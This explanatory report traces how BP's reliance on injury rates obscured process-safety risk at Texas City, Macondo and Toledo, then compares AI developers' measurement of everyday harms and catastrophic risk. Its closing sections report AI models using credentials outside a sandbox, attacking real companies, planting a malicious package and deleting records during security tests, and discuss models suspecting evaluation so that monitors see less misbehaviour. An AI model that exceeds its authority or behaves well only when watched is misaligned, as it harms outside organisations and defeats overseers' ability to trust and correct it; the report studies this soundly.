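The explanation they gave in October is hard to reconcile with what the refinery's leader had already found. Two of the year's three deaths came from the September accident, in which hot water and steam escaped from a pipe that workers thought they had isolated. The leader had reviewed that accident and reported that the workers had followed the established procedure and broken no rules. A hidden valve had concealed the pressure, and the pipework gave workers no way to check for it. Managers still proposed stricter compliance and discipline, and senior executives approved the emphasis on personal safety.

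That spring, executives had narrowed a broader warning in the same way. BP's internal auditors had reported weak leadership, poor understanding of major hazards and widespread tolerance of rule-breaking across the company. The head of refining and marketing responded by ordering reviews of vehicle safety and of hazardous jobs, to check compliance with BP's "Golden Rules". These rules mainly covered personal safety in tasks such as working at heights and entering confined spaces.

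By March 2005 the refinery's leader was telling supervisors that refining executives had been "very complimentary" about the site's progress. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved.

This is the most direct evidence that injury rates misled BP's leaders, because it connects the figure with a decision. But it is one executive's account, given after 15 people had died, and trusting a statistic too much is less embarrassing to admit than being reluctant to spend money. Documents from before the explosion do support the account. The refinery had presented its injury rate to executives as a success, and the executives had raised the refinery's bonus scores after a year with three deaths.

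### The lessons of Grangemouth

BP had an earlier warning about relying on injury rates. In 2000 its complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, had three major incidents in two weeks. Electrical power failed on 29 May, a steam main ruptured on 7 June and a process unit caught fire on 10 June. Nobody was killed or seriously injured, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive put down to "good fortune".

BP investigated each incident and then set up a task force, which made more than 800 recommendations. The task force concluded that BP had failed to notice deteriorating performance early enough, partly because it had drawn "incorrect assumptions" from the rate of injuries that kept people off work. It also found that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking".

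The British regulator published its own report in 2003. According to the CSB's summary, it said BP needed separate performance indicators for major hazards, because personal safety figures were not a reliable guide to them. The regulator also wanted company directors to monitor the risk of major accidents themselves. It thought BP's decentralised management had hindered a strong, consistent strategy for preventing them.

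Browne told staff in October 2000 that BP would learn from Grangemouth, and in May 2001 the company issued a group-wide process safety standard. Texas City's managers compared the standard with their existing programme and decided they did not need to change anything, and nobody at headquarters seems to have checked whether they were right.

In 2004 three BP engineers published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. They recommended indicators for major hazards and warned that days away from work were a poor measure of process safety. One of the three was Texas City's process safety manager, but the CSB found that a number of managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

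The Baker Panel called the similarities between Grangemouth and Texas City "striking". The poor leadership, thin training and overdue repairs at both sites are less striking, since most investigations of industrial accidents find them. The misuse of injury rates is a more specific similarity. Managers at other sites remembered Grangemouth mainly as three separate events, and the Panel suspected that BP had lost focus partly because nobody had died. It thought BP had missed an opportunity, but that nobody could know whether taking it would have prevented the Texas City explosion.

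### What the board's committee saw

The Panel never met BP's board, but it received a presentation from the company secretary, the annual reports to the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee for 1999 to 2005, and parts of some minutes. These sources are good evidence of what management sent to the directors, but they contain little about what the directors asked.

The reports did cover process safety. In the report for 2001, managers told the committee that a failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue for the company". In the report for 2002, they promised to monitor overdue inspections and losses of containment, two of the most useful measures available, but neither appeared in any later report.

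The committee instead received injury rates and company-wide counts of incidents. Major incidents involving the integrity of equipment fell from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003, and high potential incidents fell from 477 to 402. The Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly comparisons to mean much. That objection is sound for one refinery but weaker for company-wide counts. The two major incident counts differed by 26, while chance alone would typically make counts of that size differ by about 10.

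The committee also could not tell from the totals that Texas City was getting worse, and a fall in reported near misses may mean only that people are reporting a smaller share of them.

Managers also reported similar compliance problems three years in a row, which should have prompted questions. In their report for 2002, they warned that parts of the company might not have fully adopted BP's safety standards. They reported cases of non-compliance for 2003, and for 2004 they found "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of non-compliance. Each report came with a list of actions, so a director who read all three could have asked why the actions were not working. Management later told the committee that, excluding the Texas City explosion, performance for 2005 was in line with BP's "historical improvement trend".

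The Panel concluded that the board had monitored process safety based on what management presented to it. It found that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management put an effective process safety system in place. The Panel did not suggest that directors had broken any law. It found that executives either had not received the refineries' warning signs or had not responded effectively to them.

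### Reforms that stopped short of the hired rigs

After Texas City, BP replaced the 1997 policy with a much more demanding operating management system, which covered both process and personal safety. Tony Hayward, who followed Browne as chief executive, told shareholders in 2008 that BP's "intense focus on process safety continues".

The CSB had also recommended that BP appoint an independent director with experience of refining and process safety. BP instead hired Duane Wilson, a former refining executive who had served on the Baker Panel, to advise the board for five years. It also set up an executive committee on operational risk and began sending the board's safety committee a quarterly set of indicators known as the Orange Book. When Macondo blew out, no independent director had a background in refining and process safety, and no independent director on the safety committee had a background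 in offshore drilling.

The CSB worried that directors without this experience would have to rely on the company's staff to point out gaps in the company's figures. It drew a parallel with New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where a methane explosion killed miners in 2010. None of the mine's six directors had worked in underground coal mining, and they had accepted managers' assurances that methane was "more a nuisance" than a serious problem. The comparison makes the concern plausible, but the CSB only raised the question of whether an expert director would have helped at Macondo. Even an expert would have needed a way to learn about one well among many.

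The reforms did little for that well because of contracts and timing. BP had planned to extend its new system to hired rigs through their contracts, but when it amended the Deepwater Horizon contract in September 2009, it inserted the old policy it was replacing everywhere else. The amendment included some process safety requirements, but they were not due to take effect until 18 September 2010, five months after the blowout. BP's own well site leaders began training in the new drilling rules on 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout.

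In January 2010, BP's Gulf of Mexico division identified loss of well control as one of its two greatest major accident risks in drilling and classed the Deepwater Horizon as high-risk. But its plans to reduce the risk applied only to rigs that BP owned. In the Gulf, BP owned one drilling rig, Thunder Horse, and hired all the others.

The Macondo team assessed its risks with a method that BP had used since before Texas City. The team rated the cost of a well control problem as "medium", or $1 million to $3 million, a rating that called for further precautions only "where cost beneficial". It was thinking of losing the well to something like stuck pipe and did not assess a blowout.

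The clearest warning from the well itself, the inflow of 8 March, did not enter BP's incident reporting system, so it could not have appeared in incident summaries for executives. BP's rules required a report on the slow response to the inflow, but a member of the Macondo team later said that such reports were not normal practice in the deepwater Gulf.

Senior managers were on the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to celebrate its injury record. They could have learned about the well directly instead of relying on reports, but nobody asked the engineers among them about the confusing pressure test. Hopkins has argued, in work the CSB cited after Texas City, that leaders shape an organisation's culture by what they pay attention to and measure. By celebrating the injury record, the managers showed the crew which results they valued, whatever else they discussed.

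In BP's annual report for 2009, published before the blowout, Hayward told shareholders that the recordable injury rate had improved by 20 per cent and that major incidents in refining had fallen by 90 per cent since 2005. The report contained no leading indicators of process safety. No US rule required any, and directors may have known more than they published. At Transocean, the board's health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, the year 11 people died on the company's rig. The board's audit committee met 17 times that year, according to the CSB.

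### Why leaders overlooked rare disasters

Filtered information best explains the conduct of Browne and the board's committee, who were furthest from the refineries and received reports that gave no separate results for Texas City. It cannot explain the conduct of BP's refining executives, who heard in September 2004 that Texas City was a high-risk site and late that year asked for another 25 per cent cut in capital spending. The February briefing is weaker evidence of their priorities, because the explosion came only 36 days later.

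There is also good evidence that decentralisation weakened the influence of process safety staff. Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled it after the merger and spread its work around the company. This saved money but left what the Baker Panel called "a number of weak process safety voices", which had no influence on strategic decisions about the refineries.

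BP's headquarters gave the refineries precise instructions about spending, such as the 25 per cent cut of 1999, but let Texas City decide for itself whether it met the process safety standard.

Short tenures explain the failures at the refinery better than those at headquarters. Texas City had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003, but Browne was chief executive from before the 1999 cuts until after the explosion. He had more than four years to find out whether BP had kept his promise to learn from Grangemouth.

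Performance contracts rewarded executives and managers for lower costs and fewer injuries and had no measure of process safety, which gave them a reason to watch the wrong figures. But an executive with no bonus at stake could have found the same injury rate just as reassuring, and the documents don't show how much difference the pay made.

The last explanation, that rare disasters provide no feedback until it is too late, does not fit BP well. Texas City's process safety manager did warn the plant's managers in August 2004 that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents were so infrequent. But BP had received plenty of feedback from the Grangemouth incidents, the furnace fire and $136 million of process safety losses at Texas City in part of one year. Its leaders treated the Grangemouth incidents as separate events, the furnace fire as a reliability problem and the fatal steam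 accident as a matter of following rules. Falling injury rates made these interpretations easier to believe.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation for Macondo. By 2010 BP's leaders had been promoting process safety for several years, and the company's Gulf division had ranked a blowout among its worst risks. But the division planned its precautions according to who owned the rig, and BP hired almost every rig it used there.

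## What changed afterwards: penalties, monitoring and later accidents

If investigators were right about why the two accidents happened, companies that followed their advice should have had fewer major accidents afterwards. BP adopted much of the advice for its refineries, so its later record is a partial test. But BP also paid very large penalties, faced new regulations and sold many of its businesses in those years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

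### The Baker Panel's recommendations and the monitor's reports

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, or Baker Panel, made ten recommendations to BP's board in January 2007, which the US Department of Energy (2007) summarised in a safety advisory. One was to appoint an independent monitor who would report every year for at least five years, according to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*. In May, BP (2007) announced that its board had chosen Duane Wilson as the monitor.

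The table groups nine of the recommendations and compares them with Wilson's third and fourth reports.

| Area | What the Panel wanted | What Wilson reported in 2010 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Effective leadership from the board and executives; clear expectations for managers | Executives' messages were sincere, but changing the refineries' culture might take more sustained effort |
| Systems and skills | One integrated management system; more expertise; better support for refinery managers | Most of the new systems existed, but much work remained to put them fully into practice |
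| Culture | A trusting and open culture, with regular anonymous surveys | The refineries had agreed on a common vision, but sometimes still needed Wilson to prompt them about problems |
| Indicators | An integrated set of leading and lagging indicators | Nearly all the common indicators had improved, but executives and the board did not hear about many overdue actions |
| Auditing | An effective system of process safety audits | BP was still working on its audits |
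| Board monitoring | Oversight by the board, with help from the monitor | Wilson visited all five refineries and briefed the board's safety committee |

The tenth recommendation was that BP use the lessons of Texas City to become a recognised industry leader in process safety management.

These findings come from BP's own summary of its monitor's work, published in its annual report for 2010, but the summary includes enough criticism to be fairly credible.

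In the third report, published in March 2010, Wilson found significant improvement on all ten recommendations but asked for more attention to overtime, culture, compliance with engineering standards and safety instrumented systems. These systems act automatically when a reading passes a limit, for example by cutting off the feed to an overfull tower.

The same month, members of the board's safety committee and four other directors visited Texas City to see what had changed since 2005. The Macondo well blew out a few weeks later. Wilson's job covered only the five US refineries, so he would not have warned the board about drilling, however good his reports were.

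By February 2011 the refineries had cut overtime to roughly the industry norm. But executives and the board heard about overdue process safety actions only if those actions came from audits or incident investigations. This was a serious gap, because unfinished repairs had been one of the clearest warnings at Texas City. Wilson also found that some aspects of incident investigations had got worse in the second half of 2010.

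The CSB later reviewed the indicators BP was tracking, including fires, losses of containment and overdue inspections, and concluded that BP was reporting them effectively to senior executives. The CSB (2016) also closed its recommendation for a director with process safety experience, nine years after making it. It accepted BP's alternative, which was to add several directors with relevant expertise and improve the board's monitoring. One of those directors, Frank Bowman, had run the US Navy's nuclear programme and served on the Baker Panel, but he joined the board only in November 2010, after the blowout.

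### Penalties and what they enforced

OSHA fined BP just over $21 million for the Texas City explosion, the largest penalty the agency had issued up to that time. The refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so the fines equalled about eight days' profit.

| Case | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA citations for the explosion, 2005 | Just over $21 million | Safety improvements with deadlines |
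| Guilty plea over Texas City, accepted in 2009 | $50 million | Three years' probation |
| Settlement over unfinished improvements, 2010 | $50.6 million | A new schedule, with outside verification |
| Settlement of most other OSHA citations, 2012 | About $13 million | Further repairs |
| Guilty plea over Macondo, accepted in 2013 | $4 billion | Five years' probation, with monitors for process safety and ethics |

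The deadlines in BP's 2005 agreement with OSHA probably mattered more than the first fine. In the 1990s, OSHA withdrew a citation over a blowdown stack at Texas City and did not return to check. In October 2009, it alleged that BP had missed requirements of the 2005 agreement. It issued 270 citations for this and 439 for other matters, with proposed penalties totalling $87.4 million. BP disputed the allegations but settled the 270 citations in August 2010. By its own account, BP completed the work on schedule in March 2012, and independent experts verified it.

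In January 2008, the top of a large steel filter housing blew off and killed a BP supervisor, the third death at the refinery since the 2005 explosion, according to a CSB statement on the 2009 citations. The accident happened across a roadway from the unit that had exploded. OSHA thought another catastrophic accident at the refinery was still possible.

BP's US refining subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act for the Texas City explosion. Its exploration subsidiary pleaded guilty to 14 charges over Macondo, including 11 of felony manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. The manslaughter pleas were based on negligence by the well site leaders, mainly in how they handled the negative pressure test. These pleas therefore do not establish that anyone knowingly traded safety for money. The 2014 civil ruling does not establish this either.

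In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency also suspended BP from new federal contracts, and in February 2013 it barred one BP company from new contracts and leases, according to BP's sustainability review for 2012. Existing operations in the Gulf could continue. BP regained eligibility in 2014 by signing an agreement with the agency. The company's report for 2015 under that agreement, BP (2016), covers ethics, corporate governance and process safety, and includes findings from an independent auditor. A company that needs new leases has a strong reason to take such an auditor seriously, but this does not show whether the auditing prevented any accidents.

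### New rules offshore, and pressure to weaken them onshore

Before the blowout, the Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. The Interior Department dissolved the agency after the blowout and in October 2011 gave the safety work to a separate agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

From November 2011, offshore operators also had to have a safety and environmental management system, a written programme for analysing hazards, reviewing changes, maintaining equipment and managing contractors, among other things. Such programmes had previously been voluntary. In 2013 the Bureau required operators to give workers authority to stop dangerous work, and tightened the rules on independent audits.

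Members of the National Commission tracked these reforms themselves. In *Assessing Progress*, they explained that too many commissions publish reports that lose influence as the public turns to other matters.

In its final Macondo volumes, published in 2016, the CSB found that a culture of minimal compliance persisted in the Gulf. Its main objection to the new rules was that an operator could meet them by having the required programme, without showing that it had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. Regulators in Britain and Norway put more of the burden of showing this on the company.

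A regulator who checks only that a company has a safety management system repeats the mistake BP made before the blowout, when it judged its Gulf managers by whether they introduced one on schedule. But a compulsory system gives inspectors something to examine, which they lacked when the programmes were voluntary.

Onshore, the federal government was moving to weaken safety rules in 2026. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that hazardous releases from industrial accidents that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. The rise came before the proposed changes, so they cannot explain it, but it makes relaxing the rules harder to defend.

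*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reported in June that the administration had also asked Congress to eliminate the CSB. On 26 May, a chemical tank had collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers. Closing the CSB, which has no enforcement powers, would leave companies' legal duties unchanged, but it would remove the agency that worked out why the gauge at Texas City gave false readings and later investigated another overfilled tower at a BP refinery.

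### Fewer leaks at a changing company

BP's annual report for 2010 gives three years of company-wide figures.

| Measure | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 658 | 537 | 418 |
| Oil spills of at least one barrel | 335 | 234 | 261 |
| Oil spilled, excluding Macondo (million litres) | 3.44 | 1.19 | 1.72 |
| Recordable injury rate | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The first row excludes small releases and releases of non-hazardous material. The count fell by 36 per cent in two years, far more than chance would normally produce. This is the best evidence that containment improved after BP's reforms, although a change in how diligently sites reported leaks could explain some of the fall.

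The same row shows how little such a count can reveal about the largest accidents. BP excluded Macondo only from the volume of oil spilled, so the blowout apparently counts as one of the 418 losses of containment. More than four million barrels escaped from the well, and a barrel holds 159 litres:

**4,000,000 × 159 = 636 million litres**

That is about 370 times the volume of all BP's other recorded spills that year. Of the three years, 2010 had the fewest leaks.

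BP's injury rate rose in 2010, mainly because of the clean-up. The company had quickly recruited people to lay floating barriers and clean beaches, and many of them got hurt. The blowout itself accounted for nine of the injuries that kept people off work, the same number as an air crash in Canada.

These figures are not comparable with the 607 losses of containment that the Texas City refinery recorded in 2004. One refinery is unlikely to have had nearly as many leaks of the same kind as the whole company had four years later, so the definitions must differ.

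BP also shrank. To help pay for the spill, it planned to sell $38 billion of assets by the end of 2013, according to its annual report for 2011. The sales included the Texas City refinery and the West Coast business that contained the Carson refinery. If a company has five refineries with equal numbers of leaks and sells two, its total falls by 40 per cent without any refinery becoming safer. Selling the leakiest sites would reduce the total even more. Leak counts from before and after the sales are therefore comparable only if they account for how much work BP was doing, for example by dividing leaks by hours worked.

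### The Toledo fire of 2022

In the Baker Panel's survey, operators at the Toledo refinery had been the most negative about raising concerns. On 20 September 2022, a fire there killed two BP employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes it as the largest fatal incident at a BP-operated refinery since Texas City. The fire caused about $597 million in property damage, including loss of use.

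BP owned the refinery jointly with Husky, a Canadian oil company, but ran it with its own employees and under its own policies, so responsibility was not divided as it had been at Macondo.

The trouble began that morning when a leak forced one unit to shut down. This left fewer places to send naphtha, a flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. In the evening, naphtha built up in a drum beside the main crude oil tower. Board operators had no clear instructions for this and opened a valve that sent the excess to a gas plant.

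The gas plant was supposed to be out of service, but a bypass pipe still connected it to the refinery's fuel gas system. A tower in the plant filled with naphtha because its bottom outlet was closed. The liquid then overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, which normally held gas for the furnaces and boilers.

A board operator told workers by radio to drain the drum as fast as they could. The drum's pipes to a closed drainage system could not keep up with the flow. The two brothers opened the drum and released naphtha directly onto the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. They may have thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean the gas.

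Operators had little chance to work out what was happening. The control system produced 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. The CSB treats more than ten in ten minutes as too many for a person to respond to effectively.

The CSB compared the accident with Texas City:

| Feature | Texas City, 2005 | Toledo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower outlet | Closed while the tower filled | Closed while the tower filled |
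| Level gauge set for the wrong liquid | On the tower | On the fuel gas drum, where it stuck at about 67 per cent |
| Display comparing inflow with outflow | None | None |
| Automatic protection against overfilling | None | Identified for the tower but not installed |
| Response to the tower's high-level alarm | The alarm stayed on throughout the start-up | An operator temporarily suppressed the alarms |
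| Procedure | Crews informally filled the tower above the gauge's range | No approved procedure for draining the drum |
| Shift records | Poor handover | Board operator's log missing |

These similarities are more specific than the faults common to all industrial accidents. The missing automatic protection is the most significant, because staff had already identified it as a safeguard. One important difference is that at Texas City the liquid escaped through a stack before anyone realised the tower was full, whereas at Toledo workers knew the drum contained too much liquid and opened it to drain it.

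The CSB concluded that BP had failed to apply the Texas City findings on overfilling to the Toledo refinery. BP had closed every recommendation the agency made to it after Texas City, but the one on flow displays and automatic protection was addressed to the Texas City refinery, so BP could close it without changing anything at Toledo. The American Petroleum Institute had updated its advice on relief and disposal systems after 2005, but still had no general guidance on preventing pressure vessels from overfilling.

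There is less evidence about Toledo's safety culture in 2022. The Baker Panel had called it weak and recommended regular surveys, but BP told the CSB that it knew of no assessment of process safety culture at the refinery in the fifteen years since the Panel's report. Nobody could therefore tell from survey results whether the workforce's fear and distrust had eased.

Six weeks before the fire, BP had agreed to sell its share of the Toledo refinery, and the sale went through in February 2023. The CSB therefore addressed its recommendations to the new owner. One concerned the new owner's alarm policy, which measured the share of each month that operators spent facing too many alarms. Twelve hours of this is only 1.7 per cent of a 30-day month, so even a day like 20 September could look minor. The Texas City refinery had made a similar mistake when it averaged the use of crowded trailers over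 a year.

### Did better measurement lead to fewer accidents?

Deaths at BP's US refineries suggest an improvement, but they are too few to establish one. BP ran all five refineries for about five years before the Texas City explosion, or 25 refinery-years. At least two accidents in that period killed more than one person: the steam release of September 2004 and the explosion itself. Between the explosion and the Toledo fire, there were about 69 refinery-years, allowing for the two refineries BP sold in 2013. The fire was apparently the only accident in that time to kill more than one person.

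The rate fell by about 80 per cent. But suppose the risk had never changed. Each of the three accidents would then have had a 73 per cent chance of falling in the second, longer period. The chance that no more than one of them did is:

**0.27³ + 3 × 0.73 × 0.27² ≈ 18 per cent**

An apparent improvement this large could therefore easily be luck. The comparison is also biased towards showing that the reforms worked, because the first period ends with the explosion that prompted them. Any company's safety record is likely to look better in the period after its worst accident than in the period that includes it.

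A similar company that had not adopted the reforms would be a better comparison, but one is hard to find. John Bresland, then chairman of the CSB, said that much of the refining industry was "taking to heart" the Panel's recommendations, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*. The consultant who had led the Panel's assessment of the five refineries gave about 100 presentations. If BP and its competitors all became safer by following the same advice, comparing their accident rates would make the advice look ineffective.

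After Texas City, ExxonMobil developed a method for assessing the risk of overfilling and applied it to about 500 pressure vessels. It found that 30 per cent of them needed some extra protection, according to the CSB. This shows that a large refiner could look for the Texas City hazard across its plants without waiting for another fire, though it doesn't establish that ExxonMobil had fewer accidents as a result.

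BP had its own opportunity to learn in 2019, when the Toledo refinery unexpectedly lost steam. Operators opened the same naphtha valve, the same tower overflowed, and naphtha reached the same fuel gas drum. They drained it through the closed system and the sewer, and nobody was hurt. One gauge on the drum had read 100 per cent while the other stuck at about 65 per cent, and staff recorded the discrepancy in an incident report.

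The refinery noticed, measured and reported the near miss, then investigated it by asking "why" five times in succession, a common method that tends to lead to a single chain of causes. The investigators traced the problem to a blockage caused by the cold and issued two actions to prevent it. But they recommended nothing lasting to stop naphtha from overflowing into the drum, and did not act on the conflicting gauges.

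## What AI developers measure: everyday harms and catastrophic risk

The oil industry has common definitions for injuries and leaks, even if companies don't always learn from them. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Critics who compare AI developers with BP say the developers track everyday harms, such as abusive content, fraud and false answers, much more closely than catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of rare harm on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of control of a capable system.

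Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test of this criticism because it publishes data on both everyday harms and catastrophic risk. In July 2026 a panel of experts gave it the best safety grade of nine AI companies. If its measures of catastrophic risk are weak, that supports the critics more than a lack of data from a more secretive company would.

### Counts of everyday harm

Anthropic publishes half-yearly figures on the accounts it bans and the child abuse material it reports. The two sets for 2025 are in Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

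| Measure | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals against bans | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | 613 | 5,005 |

Bans doubled and child-safety reports rose eightfold, but these increases don't show that Claude became more harmful. The number of bans depends on how many people use Claude, how many of them break the rules and how hard Anthropic looks for violations, and the company doesn't publish user numbers alongside the bans.

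Better detection probably explains part of the increase in the child-safety figures, just as more diligent reporting can raise a refinery's leak count. In the first period, Anthropic described using hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. By January 2026 it was also using classifiers, which are models trained to recognise such images, including ones that nobody has catalogued.

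In the second half of the year, people appealed against fewer than 4 per cent of Anthropic's bans. Anthropic overturned about 3 per cent of those, or roughly one in 850 of all bans. This is only weak evidence that its bans are accurate, because most were never appealed against.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of organised misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas, including scams, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. Case studies show how people misuse a model but not how often. Because these include biological misuse, they also show that everyday harm and catastrophic risk overlap.

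Before releasing a model, developers send it a standard set of requests and examine the answers. The natural measure is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, though each company chooses its own requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, describes the results as mixed compared with the previous version. Anthropic also checks whether its filters block harmless requests. Fable 5.1's filters did this less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, another current model.

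False answers are easier to compare across companies, because outsiders can ask every model the same questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 and 4 per cent for two Google models, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

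Even these percentages need care, because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model knows 90 per cent of the answers and guesses at 59 per cent of the rest, while another knows 40 per cent and guesses at 11 per cent of the rest:

**first model: 10% × 0.59 = 5.9% of all questions answered wrongly**

**second model: 60% × 0.11 = 6.6% of all questions answered wrongly**

The model with the much worse guessing rate gives slightly fewer false answers.

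### Dangerous-capability tests

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do great harm. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

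In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. In November it judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had also not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The result is a yes or a no, and a rate would require much more information. In simplified form:

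**expected catastrophes a year = serious attempts a year × chance that safeguards fail × extra chance of success from the model's help**

A capability test helps estimate only the last term. Nobody has good figures for the first term, and there are no past events to check the product of the terms against, because no AI-assisted catastrophe has happened.

The tests also become less informative as models improve, because evaluators need failed tasks to see roughly where a model's limit lies. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to establish whether they could automate AI research, which might make progress too fast to control. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR could not establish an upper limit on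 its abilities.

METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. When outside tests become too easy, evaluators have to rely more on what the company tells them.

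By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in the METR publication *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Alignment assessments

An alignment assessment tests whether a model would do harm on its own initiative, for example by deceiving its users or exceeding its authority. Evaluators put the model in artificial situations and measure the rate at which it misbehaves. One test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

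That may be a large improvement. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the same model's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

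Suspicion matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Imagine a model that misbehaves half the time when it suspects nothing and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of scenarios, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 2 per cent:

**4% × 0.5 = 2%**

The 96 per cent figure makes a low rate of misbehaviour much less reassuring. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it considered that it might be in a test, and a model can consider that possibility without believing it.

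The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell from companies' alignment benchmark results whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

### When models entered real systems

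In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computers during security tests. In such tests, a model usually has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes. Anthropic reported three cases of its own on 30 July. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

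Meta also confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Anthropic has described its search in the most detail. Staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning and actions, in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agent they used to find these transcripts missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found the missing ones and a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic reported on 9 September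 that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it | It disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It knew the company was real but assumed the attack was part of the exercise |
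| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | It misread the evidence, then stopped when it realised the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Probably no more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

These incidents were near misses in terms of catastrophe, though the organisations whose systems the models entered might consider them something worse. Several barriers were missing. An outside partner had built all the exercises and told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is normal in these tests, which left the model's own behaviour as the last barrier.

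In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made the signs of a real target clearer, but this did not meaningfully change the model's actions. The model stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the target was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

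Anthropic had already given Congress its earlier explanation in a letter, which said that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. The company then walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

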